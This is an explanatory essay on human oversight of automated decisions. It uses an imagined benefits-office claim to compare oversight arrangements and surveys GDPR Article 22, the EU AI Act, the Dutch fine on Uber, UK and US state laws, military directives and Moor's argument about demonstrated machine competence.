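# Human oversight of automated decisions when machines cannot yet be trusted to decide alone

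## What human oversight of automated decisions means

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors a machine's decisions and has the knowledge, authority and time to change or stop them. An automated decision is a choice about a person or an action that a machine makes by processing data, even if a person then reviews it. The machine may use artificial intelligence or follow fixed rules, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, covers both in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Automated systems now help determine who receives welfare benefits, who gets a loan or a job, and what a medical scan shows.

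*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical, ethical and legal reasons for having a person oversee an AI system. The practical reason is that a person can catch errors and take over when the system fails. The ethical reasons are that someone stays accountable and that human judgment remains part of decisions that affect people's lives. The legal reason is that some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require oversight.

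### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, about 40 each working day. Its software reads each claimant's documents, applies the eligibility rules and calculates a monthly payment. One claimant, a part-time cleaner with two children, sends in her lease and four payslips. The software counts one payslip twice, so it overstates her income and calculates a payment of $180 a month instead of the $290 she is due under the rules. Whether the error is corrected, and when, depends on where in this process the office has put its staff.

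With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The software proposes $180 and the claim waits in a queue. If the officer who opens it compares the payslips with the income figure, she sees the duplicate and enters $290 instead. When a reviewer replaces the machine's decision with another, it is called an override. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a similar step that American states use for food benefits, called "preauthorization review", in which an experienced staff member checks a caseworker's calculation before any money goes out. In one state the check took just under five minutes a case when reviewers looked only at income, and about seven and a half when they looked at more. The imaginary office would therefore spend some 830 hours a year on the narrow check or 1,250 on the wider one. Real agencies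 generally don't have enough staff to check every case, so they choose which ones to review.

The officer may also glance at the figure and click "approve". This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The cleaner then gets $180, and a human has signed the letter.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. The software schedules the $180 letter for five o'clock, and the officer has until then to stop it. Her screen may highlight the claim because the income has jumped since last year. If she is busy with something else, the software still sends the letter.

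A human over the loop sets goals and reviews totals, but nobody checks individual claims as the software processes them. The manager might want payment errors below 6% and have auditors re-examine a random 400 claims a year. The cleaner's claim would then have a one in 25 chance of being re-examined, probably months after her rent fell due. If the audit reveals that the software often double-counts payslips, the manager can have the fault repaired, which helps later claimants more than it helps her. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar trade-off, in which the arrangement copes with large volumes but "sees individual harm late".

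With no human at all, the software sends the letter and nobody in the office watches, samples or can reverse what it does. An error stands unless the cleaner finds it herself. Few people would want benefits run this way, but it is common where decisions come fast and each one matters little. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection authority, gives the example of the ride-hailing company Grab, which makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute without human approval. Under the guidance, the choice of arrangement depends mainly on how likely and how severe the harm would be. An office can also combine arrangements. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest having a person approve each decision that is above a certain sum or affects vulnerable people, with lighter supervision elsewhere.

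Sources use these labels differently. Grab's staff regularly review the model's performance, which puts them over the loop by Darapaneni's definition, but the Singapore guidance classifies the case as "out of the loop". The guidance also treats "over" and "on" as the same thing, while *Principles into Practice*, written for military users, distinguishes them. EU ethics guidelines, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, define a human in the loop by the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle. An officer who could stop any claim but did not have to act on each one would be in the loop under the EU definition but not under Singapore's, which requires her involvement before any decision takes effect.

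### Taking part and supervising

Some of the trouble comes from the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields that gave the person different roles: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising grave actions in autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback that improves the model in machine learning. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) records that Human Rights Watch applied the phrase in 2012 to robots that select targets and use force only on a human command. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues find what may be one of the earliest loops in a diagram of a remotely supervised machine, which sends sensor readings to an operator and receives instructions back. They object that decision systems have no such circuit. For example, the cleaner's payslips come from her employer and her lease from her landlord, but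 the letter goes to neither of them.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by a causal test, which is whether the process would produce a decision without the person. If it would not, her involvement is *constitutive*, and they call this "in the loop". If the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them, her involvement is *corrective*, and they call this "on the loop".

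The two jobs can look identical. An officer may read the same claims on the same screen in both, but in one office a letter goes out only if she presses a button, and in the other it goes out unless she presses it. If she is off sick for a week, 200 claims pile up at the first office and people wait for their money, while the second office sends 200 letters with whatever errors they contain. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of levels of automation treats this difference as just one more step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time.

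Whether a process requires human approval depends on what one counts as the process. If an office holds only payments above $500 for an officer's signature, the officer must approve those payments but has no part in the rest.

Corrective involvement also varies in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when the person can act before a decision takes effect, asynchronous when she reviews past decisions and adjusts the system for the future, and anticipatory when she sets limits on what the system may do before it runs. The manager over the loop works in the last two ways. Involvement can be synchronous regardless of the length of the delay, as when an officer can pull any letter from a weekly batch before the office posts it.

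Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. A gate or a switch is not enough on its own. A clerk who has to click "approve" 40 times a day but never opens a payslip is not overseeing the decisions, even though each one requires that click. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and others, Faas and colleagues say an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, self-control (she is not exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. An office can give overseers formal authority but keep them from using it. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS reports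 that they were overworked and undertrained, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

This is also why a person's presence alone does not determine how the law classifies a decision. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no person plays a meaningful part before it takes effect, and a legal test of "meaningful human involvement" distinguishes real review from routine approval.

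Baum and Laux conclude that oversight is always corrective, so a person who must approve each decision is to that extent part of the process and not its overseer. Most official usage is broader. Under the Singapore guidance, a doctor who makes the final diagnosis with AI advice is exercising oversight, and so is any reviewer in the loop who has the knowledge, authority and time to change the result. The two usages are closer than they sound, because one person can hold both roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a wrong reading and also reports the pattern of errors to others. Likewise, the benefits officer takes part in the process when she corrects the cleaner's claim and supervises it when she reports that the software double-counts payslips. But Baum and Laux seem right to warn that someone who keeps a process running has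 less distance from which to judge it.

### Ability, competence and authority

People who argue about whether a machine can decide often mean different things. They may be asking whether it can make a decision at all (ability), whether it decides well (competence), or whether anyone has given it the right to decide (authority).

Courts have had to consider whether a machine is able to make a decision. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) discusses the Australian case of Pintarich, in which a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on a tax debt. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he owed more. The appeal judges found, by two to one, that nobody had made a decision to waive the interest. The majority's test, as Primerus summarises it, requires both a mental process of reaching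 a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. By that reasoning, the cleaner's $180 letter might not be a decision either, if no officer had thought about it. Legislatures can settle the point by statute. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions, though Counsel notes that it presumes a human is responsible for the computer's operation. Australian social security law also provides for decisions by computer program.

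Competence depends on how often and how badly a decision-maker's decisions go wrong. For American food benefits, it is measured by the payment error rate, which is the total a state overpays and underpays as a percentage of the benefits it issues. *Demonstrated competence* is evidence that a decision-maker performs a given task well enough. This evidence can come from a record of decisions or from the reasons given for them.

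An automated system has only the authority that people grant it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) compares the software to an employee who could do a task alone but must still seek approval first. Its framework rates what a system can do and what it may do on separate five-step scales. The capability rating limits the permission rating but doesn't determine it, so a strong system may work under tight control and a weaker one may run more freely within a narrow job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related point by holding an AI agent's capability constant and varying how much it does without its user. Sometimes the law sets the limit. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) covers the work of a defence practitioner who operates under a national law that keeps humans responsible for lethal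 decisions, however capable the technology becomes.

Whether a program is competent does not settle whether it has the authority to decide. Software that calculated every payslip correctly would still lack that authority if the law required an officer's signature. An office that switches on an untested program has given it authority before anyone knows whether it is competent.

### Limited at what, by which standard, and when

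"Limited capability", the commonest ground for keeping a reviewer, means little until someone names the task, the standard and the date.

A machine can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumes that an AI reader can flag wages that a caseworker has copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job that the claimant never disclosed, since nothing in the file would point to it. Performance can also depend on how a rule is structured. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on eligibility rules. Leading models got all 43 scenarios right on a British immigration rule about English-language proficiency, which offers several ways to qualify. On an invented statute with exceptions to its exceptions (A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B), Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right in March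 2026. Simpson and colleagues then reran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and it got none of the 70 right. The contrast between the two kinds of rule is useful, although the researchers' company, Aethis, sells a rule-based alternative and so has an interest in such failures.

Which errors count depends on the standard people choose. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, so two systems of nearly equal quality can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The official count also ignores small errors, which in fiscal year 2024 meant errors of $56 or less. The cleaner's missing $110 would count, but a shortfall of $50 a month would not, even though it would cost her $600 over a year. She might reasonably prefer a stricter standard.

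The date of a test matters because the systems change, sometimes without notice. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their tests in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 1.5% of the invented-statute scenarios, down from 10% a month earlier. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on a set of insurance rules, up from 96.6%, under the same name and with the same prompt. An office that had evaluated either model in March would have had an outdated result within weeks, and newer models have since overtaken both.

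### Four positions on who should decide

Some people think humans should review a machine's decisions until it has shown it can do the task competently, after which review can end. Others think certain decisions belong to people on principle, so software should never turn down the cleaner's claim by itself, however accurate its record. Their opponents think she is owed a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Critics of oversight rules, including Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, doubt that people can oversee algorithms effectively and argue that the rules let agencies adopt flawed software and escape blame for it.

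## What current laws require and the reasons they give

Since 1978, laws have required a person to be involved in certain automated decisions. Some legislators feared that machines would make mistakes. Others thought it wrong to judge people by a computer profile, or wanted someone to be accountable for the result. More accurate software weakens the case for a rule that exists only to catch mistakes, but not for a rule based on the belief that people should be judged by other people.

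### The French law of 1978 and the 1995 directive

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link state files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission on computing and civil liberties, and then to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that assessed that person's behaviour. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for the decision.

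The law's first article gave the reason that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or freedom. This reason is about dignity and applies even if the profile is correct. Article 3 also gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

France loosened the rule for public agencies in 2018 but kept it for courts. When the Constitutional Council reviewed the change, it held that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This is because the agency must be able to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm treated their case.

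The EU took up the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. The directive required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if the decision was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their work, creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, both with safeguards.

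The European Commission gave two different reasons for the ban while drafting the directive. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and it worried about institutions that judged a person by his "data shadow". In 1992 it warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. A ban on *solely* automated decisions is an odd remedy for this second worry, automation bias, because a decision may not count as solely automated when an official makes it by deferring to the computer.

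### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, keeps the rule in Article 22. People have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ..." if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A cut in the benefits office's monthly payment or the refusal of a loan would qualify. An advertisement based on a shopper's browsing history usually would not.

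*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions, as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

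Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions Article 22 restricts. It says organisations should correct inaccuracies, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination, so the reasons for the rule are both error and fairness. But Article 22 itself has no accuracy threshold, so a lender whose software never made a mistake would still need an exception to refuse applications automatically.

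The phrase "right not to be subject" left some doubt about whether a person had to object before the rule applied. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the rule as a prohibition that applies even if the person doesn't object. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could escape the rule because the bank sent the refusal.

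European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token human review is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave more detail in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it. PPC Land also reports survey research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

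### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the same Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for decisions its software made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation. It reached the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, the system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Both kinds of deactivation stopped the driver's income from Uber.

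No person intervened between the warning and the block. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the complaint, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), an Uber spokesperson calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions. A review that a driver can request after being blocked may serve as a safeguard if one of the exceptions applies, but it does not involve a person in the original decision.

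Uber would have broken the law even if the software had been right about every driver. It was free to rate drivers and remove them, and some of those it blocked may well have been cheating. PPC Land quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying, "A computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences". She added that a human should have looked first. Her objection concerns fairness to the driver, who suddenly lost his income.

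The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of some €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%. It may be overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, while the Uber case was still open, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have turned the individual's right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also have changed what counts as "necessary" under the contract exception. At present, if an online lender has staff who could assess every application within a day, a regulator can argue that full automation is convenient but not necessary. Under the proposal, the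 fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer count against the lender.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different had the text been law at the time.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. In March 2026 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first Council draft that left out the changes to Article 22. But a second draft, which Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains, kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions while putting the looser idea of necessity into a recital. An organisation relying on the contract exception would not have to show that *only*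 an automated system could make the decision. Recitals guide how courts read a law, so the lender in the example would still get much of what the Commission had offered it.

The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A coalition that includes the LDH was still appealing to legislators on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Until legislators adopt a new text, the existing Article 22 applies.

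### What Article 14 of the AI Act lets an overseer do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses human oversight through the design of the machine. Its oversight rules cover AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess claims for public benefits, rank job applicants or score borrowers. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a benefits office used software written by a company, the company would be the provider and the office the deployer.

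Article 14 mainly sets duties for the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The aim, according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

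Under point (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it closely enough to notice anomalies. The benefits officer, for instance, would have to know that the software sometimes counts a payslip twice, and her screen would have to show a sudden jump in income.

Under point (b), the officer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a provider could meet much of it with a warning and some training material, and an officer who knows about the bias may still have it.

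Point (c) covers interpretation of the output. If the screen shows only "$180", the officer has little information to interpret it with. If the screen also lists the five payslips the software counted, she can compare them with the four in the cleaner's file.

Under point (d), she must be able to choose not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Of these powers, reversal is the one that helps the cleaner if the wrong letter has already gone out.

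Finally, point (e) requires a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. For a benefits system, that might mean holding new letters while existing payments continue, because stopping everyone's payments would not be safe.

Remote biometric identification systems face a stricter requirement. If a system matches a face with a name in a database, for example, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work where it considers the requirement disproportionate. This is a large gap because a false match can do the most damage in these areas.

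Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system of this kind makes or helps to make decisions about them. Both articles are necessary. In the Polish job centres, some managers forbade advisers to use the system's override. Article 14 alone would not have changed that, because the override already existed.

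According to recital 73, these rules are meant to let people ensure that a system works as intended and decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid harm. The recital gives the significant consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the two-person check. These reasons are nearly all about error and safety. Dignity appears elsewhere in the preamble. Recital 27 refers to ethics guidelines under which AI should respect human dignity and autonomy, and recital 61 states that final decisions in court must remain a human activity.

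None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in June the Parliament approved a delay, along with other changes meant to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). According to the online edition of *Article 14* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deployer's duties in Article 26 follow the same timetable.

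### Taking part in a decision and being able to change it

An organisation can pass the test in either Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 14 of the EU AI Act and fail the other, because the first is whether a person took part in the decision and the second is whether a person could change the outcome.

An officer in an EU benefits office might read every file, phone the claimant and treat the software's figure as one piece of information among several. The claimant would then have no complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person made the decision. But if the software gives no indication of how it reached its figure, and nobody can switch it off without calling the supplier, the provider has still failed to build what Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

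The other office has excellent software, which sends letters automatically while a trained supervisor monitors a screen from which she can examine, reverse or halt anything. That could satisfy Article 14. But if she takes no part in any of the 40 letters sent on a given day, all 40 are solely automated decisions, and the office needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 22 tests for constitutive involvement and Article 14 for corrective involvement.

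The GDPR and the AI Act can both apply to the same system. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk AI, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers any software, including a simple formula that blocks an account when a rating falls below 4.5.

Regulators have brought the tests closer together in practice. The Dutch draft on meaningful intervention uses Article 14's aim of preventing harm to explain the reviewer's purpose. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. These definitions require more than either article does. An office could comply with both articles without measuring how many errors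 its reviewers catch.

### Britain: permission first, safeguards after

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, for any purpose that data protection law otherwise allows. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she wants it, and let her contest the result. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

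A ride-hailing company could therefore block British drivers automatically, as long as it offered them these safeguards. In this respect British law is already close to what the Commission wanted for the EU. The government promoted the Act chiefly as a way to help the economy and make public services more efficient, which are reasons for automation rather than review. The safeguards promote fairness and help correct errors.

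The new law writes the test of meaningful human involvement into statute. As LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* noted while the bill was before Parliament, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

A parliamentary committee has since argued that the protections are too weak. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. It argues that AI systems are opaque, that people often do not know an AI system has affected them, and that harm can spread very fast and on a huge scale, particularly to minorities. It also objects that large developers can pass liability to the weaker organisations that use their products.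 The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, emphasises knowledge and redress in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

The committee finds that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), written by a government scientific adviser in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick also cites Ben Green's survey of 41 oversight policies, which raised similar doubts. The government had two months to reply to the committee, but the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

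### Colorado and California: proof that the review was real

Two American states have tried to deal with human reviewers who merely agree with the automated decision. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decision-making, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it in November 2026, and those rules contain the presumption that has attracted the most attention.

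*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains Colorado's rule for hiring. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about an applicant, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer went against the tool's output also helps.

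The rules include the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews each candidate but also sees an AI score. The presumption still applies to him, though he can probably rebut it if he can document his review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else cannot rebut it.

All this determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the tool is covered, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of its role within 30 days. The applicant can also request a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". Employers can avoid these duties if their staff think for themselves, which is a sensible incentive. Giving credit for disagreeing with the tool is riskier, because it could tempt an employer to override a few scores just to show disagreement.

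Colorado's rules are not yet final, and a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The reason for the presumption has to be inferred from its content. It makes the employer document who judged the applicant and how, which suggests that its main purpose is accountability. The notices and the right to a fresh review serve fairness.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely on one primarily, a human reviewer must corroborate the system's output with other information, such as personnel records, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the system's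 output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

The worker then receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data. She gets no advance warning that such a system is in use. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 over its "unfocused notification requirements", and the new bill dropped that part. Only public authorities can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

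SmarterArticles considers California's requirement close to the practice at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore in 2018, where a system generated warnings and terminations automatically but supervisors could, according to the company, override it. The law requires somewhat more than that, because the power to override a system does not by itself meet the duty to corroborate its output. The article's stronger objection is that the reviewer may be checking the output against data from the same system. If the personnel file consists of that system's productivity scores, agreement between the two proves little. Much will also depend on the word "primarily", since an employer who claims to give the output less weight than that has no duty to corroborate it.

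The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, justified it by saying that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". The head of the union federation that sponsored it said "that bosses should have souls". Both objections are based on principle, but the bill's duty to discard inaccurate output is plainly meant to prevent errors too.

### Weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The best-known rule for weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand, and that the appropriate level varies with the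 weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a system that then selects its own targets.

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which is a concern about machine error. In UN talks, governments have put more weight on accountability. Under the guiding principles they agreed on in 2019, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

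Those talks take place in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years without producing a treaty. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Which rules depend on machines being fallible

None of these rules ends automatically when machines reach a given accuracy, unlike some sector rules that phase out review. But as machines improve, some would require less or would no longer be justified by the reason legislators gave.

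| Rule | Main reasons | If machines made far fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| French ban on profiles in court | Dignity | Unchanged |
| GDPR Article 22 | Fairness, error, accountability | Still applies, with one reason weaker |
| AI Act Article 14 | Error and safety | Lighter measures |
| AI Act two-person check | Error | Little reason left |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Fairness, error | Safeguards still apply |
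| Colorado's presumption | Accountability | Unchanged |
| California SB 947 | Dignity, error | Ban on sole reliance unchanged |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Error | "Appropriate" judgment could mean less |
| UN guiding principle on responsibility | Accountability | Unchanged |

The two-person check is the clearest candidate for repeal because, according to its recital, it exists to address incorrect matches. If a system almost never produced one, the second check would have little purpose. People could still object to face recognition on privacy grounds, but adding a second reviewer doesn't address that objection.

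Article 14 requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, so a provider with strong evidence that its system is reliable could defend lighter supervision. The article would still require some oversight, because those risks include risks to fundamental rights, and a system can apply a discriminatory policy with perfect accuracy.

Article 22 is harder to classify because its drafters changed their reasons for it over time. Better software would address Recital 71's concern about errors. It would not give the cleaner a part in the decision about her rent money, and that kind of participation is what the Commission wanted to protect in 1990. It could also worsen the deference to computers that worried the Commission in 1992, since officials have more reason to defer to a computer that is usually right.

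The French limit on self-revising algorithms depends on whether the agency can control and explain the algorithm. Higher accuracy would not satisfy the Constitutional Council if the agency still could not explain a decision, and an algorithm that the agency fully controlled and understood would fall outside the limit even if it made mistakes.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an EU country that trusts a system enough can already authorise full automation by law, with safeguards. Germany has allowed it since 2017 for official acts that leave no room for discretion, where a statute permits it. The German rule depends on the kind of decision and sets no maximum error rate.

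## The argument from limited capability: people decide until machines are shown to be competent

Of the reasons behind these laws, fear of error is the one that a good enough machine could remove. As an argument for keeping people in charge, it runs as follows:

1. A decision that can seriously harm someone needs a competent decision-maker.
2. Nobody should rely on a decision-maker's competence until someone has shown it.
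3. Nobody has shown that this machine is competent at this task.
4. So a person must make the decision, or supervise the machine that makes it.

Premise 3 is about evidence, so it can be true of an excellent machine that nobody has tested, and someone can accept the argument without thinking that machines are stupid. But the argument supports its conclusion only while Premise 3 is true. Once the benefits office has good evidence that its software calculates payments well, the argument no longer gives it a reason to have an officer read the cleaner's payslips. Premise 3 can become true again if the supplier replaces the model behind the software.

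The argument needs a further premise, that someone available is competent, or at least likely to decide better than the machine. A lack of evidence that the machine is competent doesn't show that a person is. The premise is plausible for benefit calculations, although caseworkers make mistakes too. It is much less plausible for a missile warning that leaves eight minutes to respond.

### Moor: competence is a matter of evidence

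The Dartmouth philosopher James Moor defended the empirical part of this argument when computers could do little of importance by themselves. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor 1979) argues that how well a computer can do a given intellectual task is an empirical question, and that people can gather evidence about it. Moor thought nobody yet knew, for most tasks, whether computers would ever match people.

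This put Moor at odds with both the enthusiasts and the sceptics of his day. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had predicted that machines would "in the visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely, because people grasp a situation as a whole in a way that no programmer could write down. Moor replied to Dreyfus that behaviour can look lawless at one level yet follow strict rules at another level that we are unaware of. He replied to the enthusiasts that the results so far didn't support their view. The program DENDRAL, for example, could match the best chemists at working out the structure of certain families of molecules, but it performed at a novice's level or worse at choosing hypotheses in most of chemistry.

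Moor cared about how well a computer decides compared with a person, and gave little weight to absolute limits on what computers can do. Logicians had proved that no computer can work out, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. But people seem to have the same limitation, so the proof is no reason to prefer human decisions.

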